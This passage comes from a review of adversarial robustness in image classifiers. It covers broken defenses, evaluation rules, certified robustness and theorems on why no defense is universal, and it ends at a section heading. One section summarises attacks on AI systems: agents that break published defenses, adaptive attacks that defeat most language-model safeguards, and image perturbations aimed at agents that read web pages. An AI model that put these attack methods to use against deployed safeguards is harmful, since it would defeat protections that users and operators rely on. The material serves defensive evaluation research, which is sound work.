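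CRDR, a network with adjustable realism, was harder to attack. At the high-realism setting it kept 21.18% accuracy at 8/255 under the best of several 10-step attacks, compared with 8.60% at the low setting. Räber and colleagues concluded that realism gives real protection. But more steps removed much of it. This table shows a separate run of white-box PGD on 5,000 images at the same budget:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
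|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

High realism improves accuracy in every row, but accuracy was still falling at 400 steps. The advantage is clearer at 4/255, where accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low. CRDR also reduces accuracy on unaltered images to about 62%, and adding it to eleven of the most robust models on RobustBench made all of them less accurate. Its main advantage over diffusion is speed, as it processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds while a diffusion purifier took over an hour. In a small test, the purifier's accuracy fell to about 20% at 8/255.

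### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them all into one network and takes predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines them:

1. Shift each layer's scores so that its favorite class has a score of 0.
2. Shift each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is 0.
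3. Give each class its third-highest score, and choose the class with the best result.

Taking the third-highest score prevents one or two badly fooled layers from deciding the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also showed that changing a blank image without limit to make the model answer "cat" produced catlike features. Robust models often behave this way, so this seemed to be evidence that the gradients were meaningful.

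Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defense. They trained models with the official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack in the middle rows adds something to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
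| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbations. The altered images still fooled the full defense, so CrossMax had mostly been hindering the search for adversarial examples. The perturbations did contain catlike features, but these were poor evidence of robustness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses from 2020, had also produced interpretable perturbations despite having little robustness.

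The first version of this attack contained an error. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the output of the previous one instead of from the original image. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 120 could therefore reach 128 in the first stage, 136 in the second and so on. The final changes were up to ten times larger than allowed, which made the defense look weaker than it was. Fort discovered the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. Their new code saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defense and data.

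### AI agents that break defenses

Researchers publish far more defenses than experts have time to attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. The model receives a paper describing a defense, along with its code, and has to produce images that fool the defense. Success is easy to measure because a program can run the defense on the images and count the errors.

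The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers. It has another 24 from a course on evaluating robustness, where the defenses were rewritten to be easy to analyze. To find the first group, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defenses with public code. They spent a few hours on each and got only 46 working. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions, and a reader who wants to check a published defense would often face the same problem.

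| Agent | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the tidy course code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defenses. Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on real code. The benchmark may also overstate the models' ability to devise original attacks, because some of the defenses already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training. But giving a model the relevant attack paper did not help it much in the early tests. The scores probably understate what current agents can do, because they date from the first half of 2025 and AI agents have since become much better at programming.

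### Defenses for language models and agents

Defenses for language models have also been broken. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them, including specially trained models and filters. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Some AI agents read pages as images, which exposes them to image perturbations too. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on such pages in November 2026. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack designed without accounting for the compression and 8.3% under one designed to account for it. For two purifiers more elaborate than JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% and from 25% to 10%. These last two comparisons used only 20 pages, and the uncertainty range for the 30% figure is 10% to 50%.

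### Rules for a credible evaluation

No fixed set of attacks can show that a defense works. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, someone can always build a weak defense that stops a given attack. An evaluator therefore has to look for the weak point of each defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines for such evaluations in 2019, and Carlini later used them to criticize SABRE. The guidelines and the later cases suggest the following rules.

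1. State what the attacker knows and can change, then allow everything this implies. A white-box evaluation should include at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the final label.
2. Attack the whole system with the simplest method that could work. One of the thirteen defenses combined three networks, four scores and a detector. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues fooled all of it every time by making the image's internal features match those of an image from another class.
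3. Keep adding steps and random starts until the result stops changing. For asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the steps to 200 and using ten starts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which is good evidence that the remaining robustness was real.
4. Use attacks that differ from one another. Three of the attacks in the Ensemble Diversity paper were minor variations on PGD, so when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.
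5. Try random noise. On a digit classifier among the thirteen defenses, a few thousand random attempts per image cut accuracy below 50%. The classifier turned out to be so erratic that it misread even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time.
6. Remove the parts of the defense one at a time to see which of them provides the robustness, and check that rival defenses score what others have found.
7. Test the attack on a model known to be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of Ensemble Everything Everywhere so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defense meant little.
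8. If the defense is random, average the gradient at every step, and say how many tries the attacker gets.
9. Save the altered images and check them with a separate program, then publish the images, the code and the trained model.

Slow defenses make these rules hard to follow. Du and colleagues report that 100 steps of PGD against a purifier can take several days. Tramèr and colleagues never tested one adversarially trained version of ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. A slow defense can therefore keep a high published score for years because few people have the time or computing power to attack it properly.

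## Certified robustness: guarantees within a stated budget

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. The proof does not depend on a search for adversarial examples, so it covers even attacks within the budget that nobody has invented yet, and gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy.

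Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated budget. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.84% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 36.69% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy on those test images lies between the two. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 41.99% under AutoAttack and may well be more robust, but a verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds.

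*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the boundary between classes, but that distance may be tiny. For deep networks, an exact check is usually too slow, so most methods either change the classifier to make a proof easier or accept a bound that is smaller than the true distance.

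### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a classifier without knowing anything about its internal structure. Others had proposed the idea earlier with weaker guarantees. The method replaces the network's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Train a network on images with random noise added to every color value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
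2. For a new image, run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
3. Run it on another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
4. From this count, compute p, a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer. The true probability is lower than p at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If p is above one half, give the answer with a certified ℓ2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

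Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2.33 for 99%.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". After an allowance for sampling error, p is about 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can make another class win the vote.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced this result. An attacker who alters the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the move. Because "cat" had 99% of the cloud, this boundary would be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the original image. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, "cat" still gets at least 91% of the copies, and after a move of 1.0 it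 gets at least 63%. Its share can fall to one half only when the image reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is the best possible without further information about the network.

This certificate covers every change of up to 5 brightness levels per value, but not the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require a p of about 99.975%. Raising σ to 0.75 would also be enough if p stayed at 99%, but more noise makes images harder to classify, so p usually falls.

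### Running time and noise

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At the ImageNet rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), the 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Using fewer copies limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.23 with 1,000 copies and only 1.91 with 100,000.

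A service that needs only the answer, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, even though the certified answer has not changed.

Several newer methods try to address these drawbacks. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification on small devices, including a Raspberry Pi. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, because a low σ cannot certify large radii and a high σ reduces accuracy at small radii.

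A diffusion model can remove much of the noise before classification, which lets the defender use an ordinary classifier. DiffPure combines the same two components, but smoothing adds a vote and a proof. Poor denoising makes the vote closer and the certified radius smaller, but the certificate remains valid because the theorem treats the diffusion model and the classifier as a single network. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoised images move further from the originals as σ grows. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on the noise that led to its worst errors.

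### Bounding the output layer by layer

Interval bound propagation certifies a single network without random noise. It starts with the range of values each pixel could have after an attack and computes a range for every later quantity. Suppose two pixel values, a and b, are both 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so each can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A unit that computes 2a − b must then output a value between 0.2 and 0.8. The next layer starts from these ranges, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network has a certificate for "cat".

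Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide because it does not track which units depend on the same pixels. Suppose one unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The true result is 2b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic gives 0.6 to 1.4, which is twice as wide. In a deep network these errors accumulate until the bounds are useless.

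Designers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which makes the networks easier to certify but less accurate. Melis and colleagues recover some of the accuracy by adding adversarial training. Their network learns to give altered images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the unaltered ones. A second term in the loss, given a small weight, penalizes wide ranges. Reducing this weight raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapses if the weight is too small. After training, a slower verifier computes tighter bounds and divides difficult cases into smaller ones.

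Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the network can magnify a change to its input. If the winning class leads the runner-up by q, the certified ℓ2 radius is

q / (√2 · L)

With a lead of 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71, and computing it takes a single run of the network. But multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, so small magnifications compound. If each of 32 layers can magnify a change by 10%, the bound is about 21, and the certified radius shrinks to 0.03. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, for example by using operations that rotate the data without stretching it.

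This restricts the choice of network. The attention mechanism in standard transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used rotations and simple shifts between neighboring positions to build ImageNet networks with up to 2 billion weights. The earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million weights.

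### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table compares certified networks for CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained ones at the same ℓ∞ budgets. SortNet has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| 2/255 | Same design, adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
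| 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| 8/255 | Same design as Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| 8/255 | MeanSparse, best model in *VanillaBench* | – | – | 75.28% |

The two zeros come from only ten images each, so a small share of the other images may be certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at 8/255.

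At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 35 percentage points below the best accuracy under attack. Loose proofs explain little of this gap, since Melis and colleagues' network has a certified accuracy less than one percentage point below its accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the lost accuracy comes from the network itself, which misclassifies 46% of unaltered images. Size and training data also matter. The network has only seven layers, while the most robust adversarially trained models are much larger and were trained on many millions of synthetic images.

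On ImageNet, researchers usually certify ℓ2 budgets:

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.0, but smoothing had already done much better in 2019. Unlike smoothing, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its guarantee doesn't carry a 0.1% chance of error. Its certified accuracy was still rising with network size. Quadrupling the network's width raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes.

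Smoothing has also improved since 2019. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that smoothing methods that use diffusion models still lead on ImageNet, although its own method is 9 to 12 times faster. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75. These figures need some caution because the same paper reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25, which is eight standard deviations. Certifying that radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies, so the result must depend on a different proof.

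All these radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter 1,000 values by 8 levels each, but a full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. Certificates for ℓ∞ also convert poorly to ℓ2. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 does not cover a change of 9 levels to a single value, even though the ℓ2 length of that change is only 0.035.

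### Certified answers can be wrong

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a model that answers "cat" to every image has a valid certificate of unlimited radius for each one. For this reason, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an adversarial example can itself be certified. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a dog by an ℓ2 distance of 3, and the model now answers "cat" with a certified radius of 1. The certificate is valid, since no further change smaller than 1 will alter the answer "cat". But the original picture is 3 away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Cullen and colleagues worry that users will take the word "certified" as evidence that an image is genuine and neglect other protection. They also recommend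 showing certificates only to trusted users, because attackers can use them to learn where not to search.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, proved that this cannot happen if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget. The original image then lies within that radius of the altered one, so the model must give both the same answer, and the attack has not changed it. If the attacker in the example could move the picture by at most 1, an answer of "cat" would mean that the model had already mistaken the original dog for a cat.

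Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for attackers who stay within a known budget. They disagree with Mangal and colleagues about how useful such a guarantee is when real attackers may not stay within a budget. Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for any model in a security-critical system, since an attacker with more freedom can make small changes too.

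### Ending the cycle of attack and repair

The main argument for certificates is that they end the cycle of attack and repair within the budget. SABRE went through four versions in one spring because of that cycle. If a network's certified accuracy is 40%, no attack within the budget can reduce its accuracy on the same test images below 40%. Mangal and colleagues extended this guarantee, apart from sampling error, to new images from the same source, assuming that no permitted change alters the right answer. That assumption is doubtful for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues found altered images within this budget that people no longer recognized as the original class.

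A deployed system can provide the guarantee for each answer only if it checks every input and rejects those without a certificate. At a budget of 8/255, even SortNet could reject up to 60% of unaltered images. The certified detector of Zhang and colleagues instead guarantees that successful attacks are rejected. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz networks the most suitable for live use because the other methods are too slow.

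The proof also has to match the software that runs the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified certifier issued false certificates because it assumed exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. An attacker who controlled the network's weights could produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray fixed this by also bounding how much rounding can change the network's scores for any input within the budget.

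## Why no defense is universal

A certificate covers one kind of change up to one limit. A universal defense would hold against every kind of alteration, on every task, whatever the attacker's resources. Each part of that definition fails for a different reason:

- Kinds of change: a model trained to resist one kind can remain open to another, and on at least one task no classifier can resist two particular kinds at once.
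- Tasks: for some types of data, any classifier that makes even occasional mistakes has adversarial examples close to almost every input.
- Attackers: if a certain type of cryptographic puzzle exists, there are language models whose harmful prompts no much faster filter can recognize.

One counterexample is enough to show that no defense is universal, and researchers have proved several. But these proofs concern artificial tasks and specially built models, so their implications for a real system depend on whether their assumptions hold there.

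### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

A model resists an attack by relying on features that the attack cannot flip. If two attacks can together flip every feature that reveals the label, a model that resists one must rely on features that the other can flip. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call such attacks mutually exclusive perturbations and prove that they exist.

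Their proof uses the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones. In a version with 900 weak features centered on 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by up to 0.2. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can make changes that total 2, enough to flip the reliable feature from +1 to −1. The table shows how two simple classifiers perform against each attacker.

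| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | ℓ1 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.83% |

The weak features sum to 90 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The ℓ1 attacker can reduce this sum by only 2, while the ℓ∞ attacker can reduce it by 900 × 0.2 = 180.

Combining the features differently would not help. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of an input labeled +1. The reliable feature still usually points to +1, but the weak features now point to −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same pattern by flipping the reliable feature of an input labeled −1. The two groups of altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier that labels 70% of each group +1 is right on 70% of the first group and 30% of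 the second.

The same reasoning applies with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 100%. Better attacks within the same budgets can only lower the total. No classifier can therefore average higher than a model that always answers "+1", which averages 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the reliable feature among the weak ones. If that feature can end up in any of N positions, the average accuracy exceeds 50% by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such tasks are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

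### The same conflict on real images

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once to see how much of the conflict remains on real images. For each training image, they ran every attack and trained on the most damaging result. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, with budgets of 0.3 (ℓ∞), 10 (ℓ1) and 2 (ℓ2). The last column counts an image as correct only if every attack on it failed.

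| Attack used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Most damaging of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000 brightness levels in total.

| Attack used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
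|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| More damaging of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without any conflict, one model could at best match each specialist, scoring 71.8% against all three attacks on digits and 66.2% against both on CIFAR-10. The combined models fell short by about 19 points on digits and about 5 on CIFAR-10.

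Gradient masking explains part of the large gap on digits. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks learned to respond strongly only to pixels brighter than about 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot brighten a black pixel past that threshold. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers can, but the gradient of these responses is zero below the threshold, so it gives PGD no information about which pixels to brighten. This network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients.

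The networks trained on all three attacks also learned to mask their gradients. Adversarial training can therefore produce gradient masking even with strong iterative attacks, once it has to cover several norms. The five-point gap on CIFAR-10 is a better estimate of the conflict itself, though part of that gap may be a failure to generalize, since the combined models reached 100% accuracy on their training images.

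Running several specialized models side by side is difficult because the system has to choose which model's output to use. Sometimes the image is enough to decide. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at the edges, so a system could send images with these areas to a model trained on rotations and all others to a model trained on ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this rule would have had better average accuracy than their combined models, which did not learn it.

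Attackers can also mix two kinds of change, for example by rotating an image half as far as the limit allows and then making half the allowed ℓ∞ change. This reduced the accuracy of a model trained on both kinds from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had less effect, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference. They proved that for linear classifiers a mixture of norm-limited changes is no stronger than the stronger of the two attacks, and that on their artificial task a mixture with rotations is stronger for a class of linear classifiers. A designer who trains on a complete list of known attacks may still miss their combinations. The computation this training requires also grows in proportion to the length of the list.

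### Accuracy under 180 attacks

The broadest test of this kind is *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ran nine types of attack on 16 defended models, including norm-limited changes, spatial distortions and changes of color. It used each type at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Defenses had improved average accuracy across the attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, report that the best model's accuracy under its worst attack was 3.30%. A model can do worse than random guessing because an attacker can exploit its predictable answers, whereas altering the image can't make a random guess less accurate.

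The 3.30% figure shows that none of these models deserved to be called robust unless the attack was named. It doesn't estimate how often a typical attacker would fail, because it depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Adding a stronger version of any attack can lower the figure but not raise it, and a model that fails at the highest strength may still hold up well at lower ones.

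The models date from 2023 or earlier, but Talluri still ranked this as the most important gap in the field in April 2026. One reason is that a full test takes a lot of computation, because it has to run every attack at every strength on every model. The review also found no network design that resists norm-limited, spatial and semantic changes together.

### Attackers who need no small change

All these attacks start from a particular image and limit how far it can change, but many real attackers have no such limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles one that the model classifies correctly. They argue that defenses against small perturbations of given images assume constraints on the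 attacker that do not reflect real security concerns.

Someone posting a forbidden picture on a website needs other people to recognize it, but it doesn't have to look like the original file. The attacker can crop it, mirror it, put a thick border around it or photograph it on a screen. Each one changes most pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so a certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover any of these methods.

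An attacker who can choose the starting image may only need to find an ordinary photograph that the model gets wrong, without altering it. Adversarial training usually makes such photographs more common. Mangal and colleagues point out that this attacker can also make small changes to an image, but that resisting them protects a system only if larger changes would have a drawback for the attacker, such as attracting a human reviewer's attention.

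### Concentration of measure

Some theorems imply that small changes are enough to defeat any imperfect classifier if the data distribution has a property called concentration of measure, as many high-dimensional distributions do. In such a distribution, any set that contains half of the inputs is close to nearly all the others.

Suppose an input is a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, and the distance between two records is the number of tosses on which they differ. About half of all records have 5,000 heads or fewer. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, so about 98% of records are either in that half or can be moved into it by changing at most 100 tosses. Mathematicians have proved comparable results for every set that contains half of the records.

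Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of records. The defender does best if all the errors are at one extreme, such as records with more than about 5,116 heads. Even then, an attacker who can change about 120 tosses can cause errors on half of all records. About 230 changes, or 2.3% of the input, are enough to cause errors on 99% of them.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved this for concentrated distributions in general. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing half of them. The proof has two steps:

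1. If the error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b₁ from every error would make up at least half. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that half. The errors are too numerous to fit into the remaining share, so at least one would lie within b₁ of an input that is supposed to be farther away.
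2. The inputs within b₁ of an error now make up more than half, so all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The theorem applies to any classifier that makes some errors, whatever its design or training, as long as the data are concentrated at the distances an attacker can cover. Bell curves, spheres, cubes and collections of independent values are all concentrated. In the coin example, the number of changes an attacker needs grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so the attacker needs to change a smaller share of a longer input.

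### A formula for the critical budget

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derived a more specific result, which he calls the Strong "No Free Lunch" Theorem. It requires the data of each class to satisfy an inequality from probability theory that implies concentration. Bell curves satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres and smooth transformations of either. For inputs with n values, the critical ℓ∞ budget is

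ε* = σ · √(2·ln(1/e) / n)

where e is the classifier's error rate on the class without an attack. For a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. Beyond ε*, the highest possible robust accuracy falls quickly, and at twice ε* it is no more than e.

If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier with a 5% error rate would have an ε* of 0.011, or 2.8 brightness levels. Against perturbations of 5.6 levels, its robust accuracy could be at most 5%. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.01% would raise ε* by only 75%. ε* is infinite only for a perfect classifier, whose error rate is zero.

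Pixels in real photographs cannot be independent, because SortNet's certified accuracy of 40% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels would then be practically impossible. Neighboring pixels resemble each other, and some whole images are brighter or darker than others. This shared variation increases σ and with it the critical budget ε*. If all 3,072 values rose and fell together, σ would be about 55 times as large and ε* would be 156 levels, so the theorem would set no limit at ordinary attack sizes. Photographs fall somewhere between these extremes, and the formula alone does not determine where.

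Dohmatob tested a small network trained on handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell slowly as the ℓ∞ budget increased, then collapsed beyond a certain point, as the theorem predicts for concentrated data. He thought this suggested that the theorem might apply more widely than he could prove, and called for more experiments. The evidence is weak because ordinary networks also collapse under attack for other reasons. Adversarially trained networks keep about 90% accuracy on the same digits with a budget of 0.3.

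### How concentrated real images are

If photographs were concentrated, any set of images as large as a classifier's error rate would be close enough to most other images for an attacker to move them into it. To test this, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for sets with few images nearby. A classifier that made errors only in such a set would be robust on most other images. They drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors.

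The Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 52.96% of images under attack at 8/255. The search found a set containing 14.22% of images, and an attack of the same size could move only 29.21% of images into it, counting those already there. Concentration could therefore explain at most about 55% of the model's errors under attack. On handwritten digits, the two figures were much closer, with 10.70% of images misclassified under attack and 8.28% within reach of the set, which suggested that the model was already near the limit.

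Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among simpler sets, each made up of all images on one side of a flat boundary. For some bell curves, sets of this shape are the best possible. On artificial data where the correct answer was 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. It also found much better sets of real images, as the table shows.

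| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Method | Images in the set | Images within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes (2019) | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Flat boundary (2021) | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Boxes (2019) | 5.28% | 28.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Flat boundary (2021) | 5.19% | 7.34% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Boxes (2019) | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Flat boundary (2021) | 1.25% | 1.75% |

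On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while the best existing model reaches about 75%. The apparent limit on handwritten digits also disappeared. Prescott and colleagues searched for each set on half of the images and measured it on the other half, so the results do not just reflect quirks of the images used in the search. This makes them stronger evidence than the distances Yang and colleagues measured between training images.

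However, the 93.7% is for a theoretical classifier that would have to give the right answer on every image outside the chosen set, and nobody knows whether any training method could find it. These measurements also count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the altered image, whereas benchmarks keep the original label. The two definitions differ when an attack changes what a picture shows, as some attacks on CIFAR-10 do. The results rule out concentration as the main explanation for current failures on these datasets, but the true limit may be lower for other reasons.

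### When a robust classifier can exist

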